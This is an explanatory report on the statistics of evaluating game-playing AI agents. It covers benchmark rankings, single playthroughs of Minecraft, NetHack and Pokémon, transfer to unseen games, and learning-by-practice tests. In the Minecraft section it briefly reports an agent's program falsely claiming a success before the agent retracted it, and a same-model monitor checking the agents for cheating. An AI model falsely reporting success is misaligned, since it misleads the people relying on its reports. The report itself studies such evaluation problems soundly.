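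The 22-point gap between the students has the same problem. Practice may have caused most of it, or the second student may have been better at games. Ouyang and colleagues can safely conclude that the agents fell far short of these two people, and the gap between agents and students is large enough that the agents would probably fall short of many other people too. If a later agent scored 58%, it would beat one student, but that would be weak evidence that it had reached the level of a typical beginner.

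### Ranking many agents at once

GameWorld's leading agent completed one more task than the two tied for second. The top five of the ten agents that used named actions scored between 18.8% and 21.2%, a spread of 2.4 points. If five agents had the same true success rate and a standard deviation of 1.2 points per pass, the best and worst would differ by 2.8 points on average. Random variation between runs could therefore be enough to produce the order of the top five.

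The top-scoring agent in a long table is also likely to have been lucky. Among ten equally good agents with the same standard deviation, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 points above the true rate. New runs of the leading agents would give a fairer estimate.

Testing every pair of agents increases the chance of finding a false difference. GameWorld's 18 agents form 153 pairs, so even if all were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would declare about eight differences real. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes two standard corrections. Both use p-values, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the agents were equally good. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, then the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, continuing until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Only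 the differences before that point are declared real. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false claims among the differences declared real.

StarDojo's seven models form 21 pairs, so Holm's method requires a p-value below about 0.0024 for the clearest difference, which is GPT-4.1's 8.7-point lead over last-placed Gemma 3. For a wider pool of tasks, an unpaired comparison using the average split between tasks and runs gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is too high. On these exact 100 tasks, the same lead is about six standard errors and almost certainly real. The published totals can therefore separate the best model from the worst on StarDojo-Lite, but they don't firmly establish any ranking for early Stardew Valley tasks in general, though paired results might.

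Researchers met these problems in game tests before language models became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined methods for training agents on 26 Atari games. Most papers had compared these methods using three to five training runs. They ran five methods 100 times each and found that reliable estimates of the median score needed 50 to 100 runs. The fuller results suggested that two of the methods ranked in the opposite order from their published scores.

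"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends giving an interval for each score and estimating how often each method would take each rank. Both use the bootstrap, which draws new sets of results at random from the existing ones and recalculates the score thousands of times. The paper's version resamples runs within each game but keeps the games fixed, so, like StarDojo's ±, it doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

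Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate. It suits progress scores but would be useless for StarDojo's success rates, because it would be zero for every model. GPT-4.1, for example, failed 87% of its runs, so the middle half consists entirely of failures.

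A simple null test, which compares two sets of results from the same model, can catch mistakes in any of these methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes one. If an analysis of game results regularly finds a difference between two sets from the same agent, its intervals are too narrow.

### A reporting checklist

- Say whether the claim covers these exact tasks, other tasks in the same game or other games.
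- Give the number of tasks, groups of related tasks and runs per task, with successes as counts as well as percentages.
- Label every ± as a standard deviation between passes, a standard error or a 95% interval.
- Use a Wilson, Bayesian or exact interval for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%, and allow for repeated runs and related tasks.
- Publish the result of every run, so that others can make paired comparisons.
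- For each claimed lead, give the paired difference with its interval, and state how many pairs of agents were compared.
- For a human baseline, give the number of people, their experience and how many attempts each had.

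## Judging a single long playthrough

Error bars and paired comparisons need many tasks or repeated runs, but much of the best-known evidence about game-playing agents consists of one agent finishing one game once. In autumn 2026, reports of single playthroughs described AI agents defeating the final boss of Minecraft and winning NetHack.

A completed run proves that an agent can finish the game under the conditions of that run. Good records of the run also show where the agent lost time and how it dealt with its mistakes. But one run can't show how often the agent would succeed again.

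### The Minecraft run of October 2026

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which they put four copies of a coding agent into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. To reach the dragon, players have to make tools, build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether and collect materials there for twelve Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead to an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where the dragon lives. Ten crystals there heal the dragon until the players destroy them.

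Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back, without ever seeing the screen. One program might make a character walk to a location and mine all the iron ore nearby. The agents shared notes and talked through the game's chat, but their instructions contained no strategy and assigned no roles.

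The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The four players made roughly 24,000 model calls, which cost an estimated $520 at Google's introductory list prices or $1,040 at its standard ones.

| Milestone | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Portal to the Nether lit | 1 h 42 min |
| 15 ender pearls in a shared chest | about 5 h 30 min |
| Stronghold's position calculated | 10 h 46 min |
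| Portal to the End lit | 13 h 17 min |
| An agent points out that the crystals heal the dragon | about 21 h |
| Last crystal destroyed | 26 h 35 min |
| Dragon defeated | 27 h 14 min |

Just over half of the run came after the portal to the End opened. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and nearly eight hours passed before one of them pointed out the problem with the crystals, which heal the dragon. That agent then worked out that they could climb beside each pillar on stacked dirt and break the crystal by hand. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a lot about Minecraft in training, and beginners' guides explain what the crystals do, so the agents had probably failed to use something the model knew.

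The records also show how the team recovered from mistakes. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, which would vanish if nobody picked them up in time. Two agents sent the exact location and the deadline to a nearby teammate, which collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. If the eyes had vanished, the team would have had to gather the materials again, and bringing blaze powder back from the Nether had already taken more than six hours.

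Some of the agents' reports were false. One program reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent that wrote it retracted the claim two minutes later. The evidence for the win is stronger, because the game server logged the achievement for defeating the dragon. A fifth Gemini agent watched for cheating and found none. It used the same model as the players, so it might share their blind spots, but the researchers also checked a sample of the logs.

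The conditions limit what the win shows about the agents' ability. Mineflayer gave the agents exact data on the blocks and creatures around them, even behind solid rock, and on the dragon's internal state. A plugin planned their walking routes. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The run is good evidence that the agents could write working code, coordinate and pursue one goal for more than a day, but no evidence that they could play from images, which Faldor and colleagues say remains much harder.

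They describe the run as the first in which AI agents completed Minecraft with only the standard library and no game-specific help. Two community projects had already reported dragon kills with more help. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, on the harder Normal difficulty. The other played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for fast completion. The three wins came under different conditions, so they can't be treated as repeats of one experiment.

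### What one success implies about the success rate

The team of agents won Minecraft on the first launch that Faldor and colleagues tried, so they did not pick the win from a series of failures. But by a one-sided 95% standard, one success in one run excludes only true success rates below 5%, because an agent with a 5% rate would still win its only run one time in 20. The same team of agents could win nearly every time or only one time in ten.

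More runs would narrow this range quickly at first. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit is 0.05 raised to the power 1/n. The costs below assume $520 per run.

| Runs, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $520 |
| 2 | 22% | $1,040 |
| 3 | 37% | $1,560 |
| 5 | 55% | $2,600 |
| 10 | 74% | $5,200 |
| 29 | 90% | $15,080 |

In Chen's Slay the Spire results, the best models win far more often at the easiest setting than at the hardest. One winning run at each setting would have made them look equally reliable at both.

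Even the 5% limit assumes we would have heard about the run if it had failed. Suppose 20 teams each try once with an agent that has a 5% chance of winning. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them wins, and the winner is the team most likely to publish. Unfinished runs do sometimes get attention. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which Astra got further than any other AI system. After a monster called a creeper blew up its character, the agent farmed for hours.

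The time limit also affects the result, just as a step cap does in shorter tests. The Gemini run would have counted as a failure under a 24-hour limit, so a success rate for this kind of game needs to be reported with the time limit used.

### Why thousands of actions are still one trial

All 2,783 programs came from one team in one world, and each changed the conditions for the next. They would be a large sample only if each had started in a fresh world with no knowledge of the others. No agent could practise fighting the dragon until the team had opened the portal, and for hours the team kept fighting without dealing with the crystals. The 69 deaths to the dragon were therefore not 69 separate tests of how well the agents fight.

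The programs also shared code. More than half of them, 1,519, referred to the same counter, which the agents had written to stop leftover programs. A mistake in that counter could have caused hundreds of failures at once.

The adjustment for related tasks gives a sense of the effect. About 22% of the programs ended in an error. If the programs were independent, the standard error of that figure would be 0.8 percentage points. With a correlation of just 0.05 between programs in the same run, they would carry as much information as:

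2,783 ÷ (1 + 2,782 × 0.05) = about 20 independent programs

The standard error would then be about 9 points. Continuing the run for another month would hardly reduce it, because at a correlation of 0.05, any number of programs from one run would provide no more information than 20 independent programs. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and measuring the real correlation would take several runs. A single run also provides only one observation of whether the team defeats the dragon, however long it lasts, so estimating how often that happens would take several runs too.

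The programs are enough to describe this run. Anyone with the logs can check which errors recurred, how long each took to fix and whether the fix worked afterwards. For example, 19 minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. All four agents then included a helper function with the fix in their programs, 655 in total. This shows that the agents passed on a lesson and kept using it, but a different team might not have noticed the problem so early.

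### GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win

In NetHack a character's death ends the game, so an agent can't win by dying hundreds of times and coming back. Early language models were far from winning. The best of them on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress over five random seeds.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026 after 37,140 turns. Kenny, a blogger who had spent months trying to get language models to play NetHack well, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie on Hardfought, a public server. It built its own harness, including helper programs for tedious actions and files for its notes, and Kenny wrote none of the code.

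The agent played with open access to reference material, including the game's source code. Experienced human players also often read the code, because NetHack comes with so little explanation. The run therefore tested whether Astra could apply NetHack's rules over a very long game, but not whether it could discover them. Kenny thinks applying them is the difficult part, since a model may explain a danger well and then walk into it.

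The win came on the third of three attempts. One success in three attempts rules out only success rates below 1.7%, while one success in a single attempt would rule out rates below 5%. Leaving out the two failures would have made the evidence look about three times as strong by this measure.

The estimated success rate of one in three is also likely to be too high if Kenny meant to continue until the agent won. Suppose many people test agents with a true success rate of 20%, and each stops at the first win. Those who win on the first attempt report 100%, those who win on the second report 50%, and so on. Their reported rates average 40%, twice the true figure. If Astra carried its harness and notes from one attempt to the next, the three attempts weren't repeats of the same test, because the agent may have improved between them.

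*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins by earlier bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. A Valkyrie is indeed one of the easier characters. But Kenny reports that Astra also came close to winning on its first attempt, which is some evidence against pure luck.

Ryan and colleagues work for Antithesis, a software-testing company whose own system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. The system searches through many courses of play, so this figure can't be compared with the success rate of an agent that gets one life. Testing on many seeds, as they do, is still the right way to find out how much a win depends on an easy dungeon. An agent like Astra could play a set of random seeds with several characters.

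### The Pokémon playthroughs

Pokémon was the first game to make long AI playthroughs widely popular. In the original games, Red and Blue, the player crosses a region, wins eight badges from gym leaders and defeats a final group of opponents. Losing a battle sends the player back to an earlier place, so progress is slow but rarely lost for good.

In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red, after reporting that the model had won three badges. That May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on a stream run by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer. Gemini's harness gave it a text map of the areas it had explored and let it call other copies of the model to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Claude had less help with navigation, so Gemini's win didn't show that it was a better player than Claude.

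Zhang also changed the harness during the run. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists that playthrough at 813 hours and a second one, with a fixed harness, at about 406. The second run is better evidence of what the agent could do without further human adjustment. The halved time doesn't show that the model had improved at the game, because the final harness included what Zhang learned from watching the first run.

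OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison. On another independent developer's stream, o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps, and in August 2025 GPT-5 finished it in 6,470. o3 took almost three times as many steps, which is a large difference, but each figure comes from one run. The step counts can't be compared with Gemini's hours unless we know how long each step took.

Miranda's *Así es Claude Fable* (2026) and Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* (2026) report that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, without help. This is a clear advance on three badges, although "without help" can mean that nobody gave the model hints, that it had no special navigation tools, or both. The newsletter Latent Space lists Pokémon among the demonstrations at GPT-6 Astra's launch, but a demonstration shows what a model can do at its best,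 not how often it succeeds.

*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jev finished the game in under a week. Jev, which isn't a language model, chose its moves from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it past dead ends. The result depended on Jev, its coach and the software that produced the options, so it can't show that Jev alone plays better than a language model.

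### How to read a report of a playthrough

The number of attempts should include those that led to changes in the harness. derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes four months of improvements to an agent for a text adventure, including a map tool and a routine for testing hypotheses. The agent first won the morning after two more small changes. Counting only that last run would give a success rate of 100% and leave out the earlier failures that the developer learned from. To test the finished agent, the developer would need to run it several more times without changing it.

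Readers should then find out who could end a run and whether they had set a limit beforehand. An experimenter who stops bad runs early and lets promising ones continue will report too many successes. It is fairest to fix a limit on time or money and count every run, including any that crash. The Minecraft server restarted six times during the Gemini run, and each time the game resumed from a recent save. That seems reasonable for a technical fault, but letting the experimenter also reload after a disastrous mistake would change what the run tests.

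Help can come from people, other models, reference material or the harness. The harness alone can make a large difference, as ARC Prize's two sets of scores for Astra showed. A report should list help given during a run separately, with the time and exact wording, so that readers can see which milestones came before it. A hint about one stuck door may save an hour, or it may let the agent finish a run that it would never have finished otherwise.

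Public logs let other people check all this. Kenny links to the server's record of the winning NetHack game and lets readers explore all three runs. The project behind the Claude Opus 5 dragon kill has also published a dataset. Faldor and colleagues recorded every program, message and game event, but their paper doesn't mention a public release. A video, particularly an edited one, is less useful because it may leave out failed attempts and the text the agent received.

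Milestones are comparable between runs when the game records them and every agent has to reach them under similar conditions. Gym badges in Pokémon Red and Blue meet this standard fairly well, as does entering the End in Minecraft. The time taken to find the stronghold is not comparable if one agent starts in a random world and another in a world chosen for speed.

Comparing playing times also requires deciding which hours to count. Faldor and colleagues mention that people take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story. The agents took 27 hours, but four of them played at once, for a total of about 109 player-hours. Each had a program running only about 40% of the time, so active play totalled about 44 hours. The agents were faster than people by the first count, slower by the second and about equal by the third. The Minecraft world also kept running while the agents were thinking.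 In a playthrough of the puzzle game Portal that Notebookcheck describes, the game froze whenever GPT-6 Astra needed to think, so its playing time leaves out the model's delays.

When full repeats cost too much, a team can save the game at an important milestone and restart from there. In the Minecraft run, the fight in the End took 51% of the time. If spending was even throughout, ten restarts from the moment the portal opened would cost about $2,700, roughly half the price of ten complete runs. The team would have to restore the agents' notes as well as the world, and discard anything the agents learned in later attempts. The team could then estimate how often the agents defeat the dragon from that point, but not how often they get that far.

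## Testing whether performance carries over to other games and to other work

Repeating the Gemini run a hundred times would show how often those four agents defeat the Ender Dragon, but not whether they could run a farm in Stardew Valley or do bookkeeping. An agent generalises when its performance carries over to conditions it hasn't met before. Researchers test this with material, such as a game, that they have kept out of the agent's training and tuning.

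The new conditions can differ from the old ones a little or a lot:

| What changes | A test that would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The random world | Fresh maps that nobody used while building the agent | Good for agents trained inside a game |
| The task, in the same game | Tasks withheld from training and tuning | Fair |
| The rules or graphics | The same tasks with edited recipes or artwork | Thin for open game worlds |
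| The game | Whole games withheld from training and tuning | Growing quickly, but each study covers few games |
| The kind of environment | Training on games, then testing on something else | A few experiments with small models |
| Real work | Grading by people who would use the result | Mostly indirect |

An agent can handle a large change and still fail at a smaller one. For example, it may do well in a new game that resembles an old one, but fail in the old game when someone swaps two recipes.

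### New worlds and new tasks

The classic evidence on new worlds comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple games that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019. Software generates every level, so the researchers could train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on others it hadn't trained on. They varied the training set from 100 levels to 100,000. With small training sets, agents did far better on the training levels than on new ones. In some games the gap closed only after about 10,000 levels. Until then, a high training score partly reflected memory of particular levels, even though the rules and graphics stayed the same.

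General multimodal models usually haven't trained inside the game, but developers can still tune the harness around a model to particular tasks. StarDojo-Lite has 100 public tasks, and a developer who reads the failed runs, adjusts a prompt and tries again is fitting the harness to those tasks. To check whether the improvement carries over, the developer could run the old and new harnesses on a random 200 of the full benchmark's other 900 tasks. Absolute scores may be lower there because the full set extends further into the game, so the difference between the two harnesses is the better figure to compare.

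### What the model already knows

Models are trained on a lot of text about Stardew Valley, so a success there may come from memory instead of reasoning. An agent that gives Haley a coconut may have inferred from her earlier reactions that she would like it, or it may have recalled her preference from the wiki. The state check records a success in both cases.

Using such knowledge is fair, since people read guides too, but it becomes a problem when a researcher uses the score to predict how an agent would cope where no guide exists.

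Changing a game's rules is one way to separate recall from reasoning. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings were legal, then asked again with the starting positions of knights and bishops swapped. Its accuracy fell from well above chance to about chance. GPT-4 is now very old and a current model would probably do much better, but the same method would work in a farming game. StarDojo already modifies Stardew Valley, so its developers could change the materials needed to craft a furnace or make parsnips take nine days to ripen.

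Changed rules can also make a game harder for any player, so human players need to be tested for comparison. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 60% to 35% after a change, while that of first-time human players falls from 50% to 45%. The added difficulty would then explain only about 5 points of the agent's 25-point drop. The obvious candidate for the other 20 is that the agent can no longer rely on what it remembers about the original game. Changed graphics need the same check. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) found that people took much longer to finish a simple platform game when the researchers disguised its ladders, keys and enemies, because people also rely on what they already know.

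Researchers have several other ways to limit prior knowledge, and all of them lose value with use.

Keeping a test game's name private stops developers from tuning a harness to it directly, but the game may still be in a model's training data. If the game is commercial, a model may recognise it from the title screen. Developers can also use each round of scores to see which changes helped, and so gradually fit their agents to a game they have never seen.

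The script of the courtroom game Ace Attorney is online, so models may have seen it in training. *lmgame-Bench* therefore disguises names and paraphrases the text, which works until the new version is also in the training data. *MINEEXPLORER* instead filters out tasks that depend on knowledge of Minecraft.

ndwang (2026) chose the game for *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* because it had just come out. But the sequel keeps the core of the original, and fans start writing guides on the day of release.

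ARC-AGI-3 uses invented games, which had no guides when they appeared in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score with the adapter harness, and ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. However, every developer knew from the public examples what kind of puzzle to expect.

A model could score near 100% on invented games without anyone cheating, simply because it has become good at working out unfamiliar rules. Testing it on a new batch of games would help show whether it has, especially if the designers dropped some conventions of the original games, such as the small grid. If the score holds, the ability extends beyond the original games.

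### Games the agent has never played

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) has a test set of ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II, Civilization and Pokémon Crystal. Three of the ten are held out: their titles are secret and they run on a private server. Agents receive raw screenshots and a short description of the controls and goals, with no maps, overlays or data from the game's memory. The games keep running while the model generates its next action.

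In May 2025, five models tried each game once, and all of them scored 0% on all three secret games. They did almost as badly on the public games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, an average of 0.48% across ten games. It scored only on Kirby's Dream Land, where it reached one checkpoint 4.8% of the way through. Because so many scores were zero in both sets, the results don't show whether agents did worse on unfamiliar games.

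Three games are also a small sample. An agent that can reach the first checkpoint in 63% of similar games would miss it in all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 5%). More runs of the same three games wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much.

Zhang and colleagues checked why the scores were so low. Pausing the game let GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reach the same Kirby checkpoint as Gemini, but no model got further. In three practice games, Claude clicked all ten targets and finished eight of ten mazes, but completed only one of ten exercises in dragging a marker along a path. One of the researchers finished all three practice games through the same interface. An agent that can't drag a mouse will fail at many games for that reason alone, and those failures are weak evidence of how well it adapts to new rules.

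The software measures progress by matching the screen to frames from YouTube walkthroughs, so every game scored this way has a published walkthrough that a model could have learned from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides may have reached the training data despite their precautions. All five models are long out of date, so the scores are an early baseline for this line of work and provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

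Other researchers train one agent on many games and then test it on a new one. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, built on a Gemini model, that plays three-dimensional games from the screen. The researchers tested it on new tasks in the games it had trained on, and then in two games withheld from training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. It did significantly better than its predecessor SIMA 1 in both withheld games.

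Minecraft was held out only in the sense that SIMA 2 had not practised playing it. The Gemini model inside SIMA 2 had surely been trained on text about the game. The comparison with SIMA 1 is also limited because the two agents differ in both their underlying model and their training. Comparing SIMA 2 with the same Gemini model, given the same controls but no game training, would isolate what the training added.

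*SIMA 2* also reports that people new to the games found the held-out tasks difficult, and suggests that the agent's first attempts are approaching theirs. Beginners are a fair but easy standard for a first attempt, and the comparison doesn't show whether the agent would improve over the next ten hours as a person would.

The DeepMind team also tested SIMA 2 in explorable scenes that another model, Genie 3, generated from prompts. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in these worlds, for which no walkthrough can exist. The scenes have few rules of their own, so they test movement and recognition much more than planning. In another experiment, Gemini set tasks for SIMA 2 in a new game and scored its attempts, and SIMA 2 learned new skills by training on the results. Once this training began, the game was no longer held out, and the gains depended partly on how accurately Gemini judged success.

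Three other projects report transfer to unseen games, each with a different comparison:

| Agent | Training | Unseen games | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS (ByteDance, 2025) | More than 500 billion tokens of game and other data | Three-dimensional browser games | Close to people new to the games |
| Lumine (ByteDance, 2025) | Play in Genshin Impact | Wuthering Waves and Honkai: Star Rail | Completed missions of 100 minutes and five hours |
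| NitroGen (Nvidia, 2025) | 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games | Games withheld from the video | Up to 52% better than the same network trained from scratch |

Lumine's long runs in the new games are impressive because the agent had no further training before playing them. But Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same studio as Genshin Impact, and Wuthering Waves closely resembles it. Menus, quest markers and much of the control scheme carry over. A successful move from Genshin Impact to Stardew Valley would be stronger evidence of generalisation.

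NitroGen's 52% figure, by contrast, measures how much experience with earlier games helps after training on some play from the new game. It compares an experienced network with one trained from scratch, and both get that training. The 52% is a relative gain, so if the network trained from scratch succeeds in 10% of runs, the experienced one would succeed in about 15%, and a starting rate of 40% would rise to about 61%. It is also the best case in the study.

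### Learning a game by playing it

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models improve at a new game with practice, as people who start badly usually do by their tenth attempt. The agent repeatedly plays the first five days of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns has to be kept in its notes or in the summaries that the software makes when the conversation grows too long.

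Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results on 1 July. Over 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no improvement. They also explored little. They repeatedly chose from a few types of starting deck, although the game allows 32 broad types and the choice can double the highest achievable score.

The agents' tactics explain part of the failure. Players lose cards to fatigue, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A random player loses 3.5 cards a round and an expert about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so they got roughly half as many rounds per day as an expert. With a strategy guide, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They struggled to apply even lessons that somebody else had written down, so a poor memory for lessons can't be the only reason they failed. A later, more detailed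 guide had a larger effect.

Epoch AI has since changed the test several times, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page records:

| Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Score becomes the best of the last two playthroughs instead of an average; at least ten repeats per model instead of one to three; a comparison run with only two playthroughs |
| 11 August | Every model runs with two memory settings, and the better result counts |
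| 19 August | Results from human players added |
| 22 September | One card banned; five repeats instead of ten; one memory setting for most models; an extra version in which helper agents can play |

The most important addition is the comparison run. One group of agents gets ten playthroughs, and another gets two and is told to score as highly as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two groups' best-of-two results. Taking the better of two attempts raises both groups' scores by a similar amount (about 0.56 standard deviations if results are normally distributed), so most of the effect cancels out.

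At the end of July, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5, in one experimental setting, completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other leading models gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou may have left out Opus 5.5 because its gain came in only one setting.

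A gain of two objectives is still hard to distinguish from luck. If we assume that single playthroughs vary with a standard deviation of two objectives, five repeats per group give the learning score a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 objectives. Opus 5.5's gain is well above that margin, but the gains of two to three objectives are close to it. Changing the memory setting affected scores by a similar amount. When the software summarised the history earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives) higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

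Epoch AI acknowledges a flaw in its comparison with people. People can't forget the game and start again, so the learning score for the thirteen participants who completed the experiment is the gain from their first two playthroughs to their last two. They knew the early attempts didn't count, which may have lowered those scores and inflated the gain. The transcripts show that they took the early attempts seriously, so the bias is probably small. Still, the finding that a model learns "almost as much as humans" is based on slightly different measures for models and people.

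GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the report summaries on Epoch AI's author page, *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip the planning and fatigue management that the test was meant to measure. The ban is reasonable if the aim is to measure broad skill at the game, but finding a trick that breaks a game is also a form of discovery, and arguably the one a company would most want, or most fear, in an agent at work. Epoch AI plans to keep running a version with the card allowed, which is the right approach if it publishes both results.

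Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, objected that the set-up holds agents back. The agents' notes contained contradictions and filled up with anecdotes, so the auditors wanted the software to force regular tidying. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability being tested. Each position makes sense for a different claim. A low score with untidy notes shows how an agent would behave if left alone, but it can't establish how much the model could learn with better software.

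### Do game scores follow general ability?

Strong models tend to do well at games and at most other things. *lmgame-Bench* compares 13 models' scores on its games with their scores on other tests and finds that individual games correlate with particular abilities. For example, scores on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban correlate with maths and coding, and scores on Ace Attorney correlate with language. Epoch AI plots models' EBR-bench scores against their scores on its Capabilities Index, a single measure of general ability estimated from many benchmarks.

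A correlation like this helps researchers notice when a model does much better at a game than its index predicts, so they can check for contamination, special training or a real strength. The correlation doesn't show that the game and the other test depend on the same skill, because newer and larger models improve at many unrelated things at once.

Suppose a game score and a maths score each have a correlation of 0.8 with the computing power used to train a model, and nothing else connects them. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An analyst can remove the influence of a third quantity with a partial correlation:

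partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the game and maths scores, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with computing power. If the two scores correlate at 0.70, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or only 0.17.

Small samples also make these correlations less reliable. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.88. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the models usually come from the same company and share training data. An analyst who compares six games with 20 other tests gets 120 correlations, of which about six would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

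Some of the correlation between games and the Capabilities Index may also be built in, because the index includes game results. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists EBR-bench, BALROG, chess puzzles and a set of mystery games among the 59 tests behind the index. One test among 59 probably adds little to the correlation, but an easy fix would be to refit the index without any games before comparing it with one.

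A general index also hides differences that matter to users. GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, but according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, it led on maths and not on software engineering.

### Does training on games improve anything else?

Researchers can avoid the problem of shared causes with an experiment. They train a model on a game and compare its performance on an unrelated task before and after the training.

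The May 2025 preprint of lmgame-Bench reported that training a model on a single game by rewarding good play also improved its results on games it hadn't trained on and on planning problems outside games. Those problems included stacking blocks into a given order, which is quite close to pushing boxes around a warehouse.

In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Yunfei Xie and colleagues tested whether training a model on games would improve its performance in maths. They used a method called ViGaL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, on two games. In one it steered a snake around a grid, and in the other it judged how far an object had turned between two pictures. The training contained no equations or worked solutions, but the model's average on three visual maths benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. A version of the same model that other researchers had trained on maths problems averaged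 50.1%.

A gain of 2.9 points from playing Snake is surprising, though the half-point lead over the maths-trained model is too small to mean anything. The main doubt is about what caused the gain, because reward training on any subject can improve a Qwen model by getting it to use abilities it already has, such as reasoning for longer or writing its answer in the right format. Rulin Shao and colleagues showed this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised its score on a maths test by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

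Comparing the model before and after training can't rule this out. A better control would be a second copy of the model, trained on the same pictures for the same amount of time, but with rewards that don't depend on good play. If only the model with real rewards improves at maths, it has learned something from the game. Repeating the experiment with another company's model would also help, since random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family much less.

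### Two readings of the same results, and real work

An optimist can point to how quickly models have overcome their early failures. In May 2025 the leading models could barely leave the first room of an old video game. By late 2026, general models had solved invented puzzle games and begun to improve at an obscure board game through practice. Researchers had built separate agents for Go and StarCraft II, but they did not need to do so for these games. On this view, games draw on broad abilities such as exploring, remembering and correcting mistakes, which agents will also bring to office work. The ViGaL result is a small sign that the benefits of training on games can transfer.

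A sceptic would answer that AI companies now train on so many tasks that outsiders can't tell which games are new to the models. Epoch AI took a similar view of its own results in July, interpreting the flat scores as a sign that models remain limited by their training and adding that focused training could probably raise them. The improvement since then is as consistent with that prediction as with the optimist's. Transfer has also been strongest between similar games, and the measured gains outside games are a few points on small models.

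Performance probably carries over to other games, because tuning to one benchmark can't easily explain progress on a dozen that differ as much as Slay the Spire, ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers. It is more doubtful that performance carries over to work, because a model can improve at both games and office tasks without either one predicting the other.

Direct tests of work give reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page summarises a November 2026 trial in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general ability. Those two are roughly level on the index, yet Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on the work tasks. The trial does not show whether game scores would have reflected that difference.

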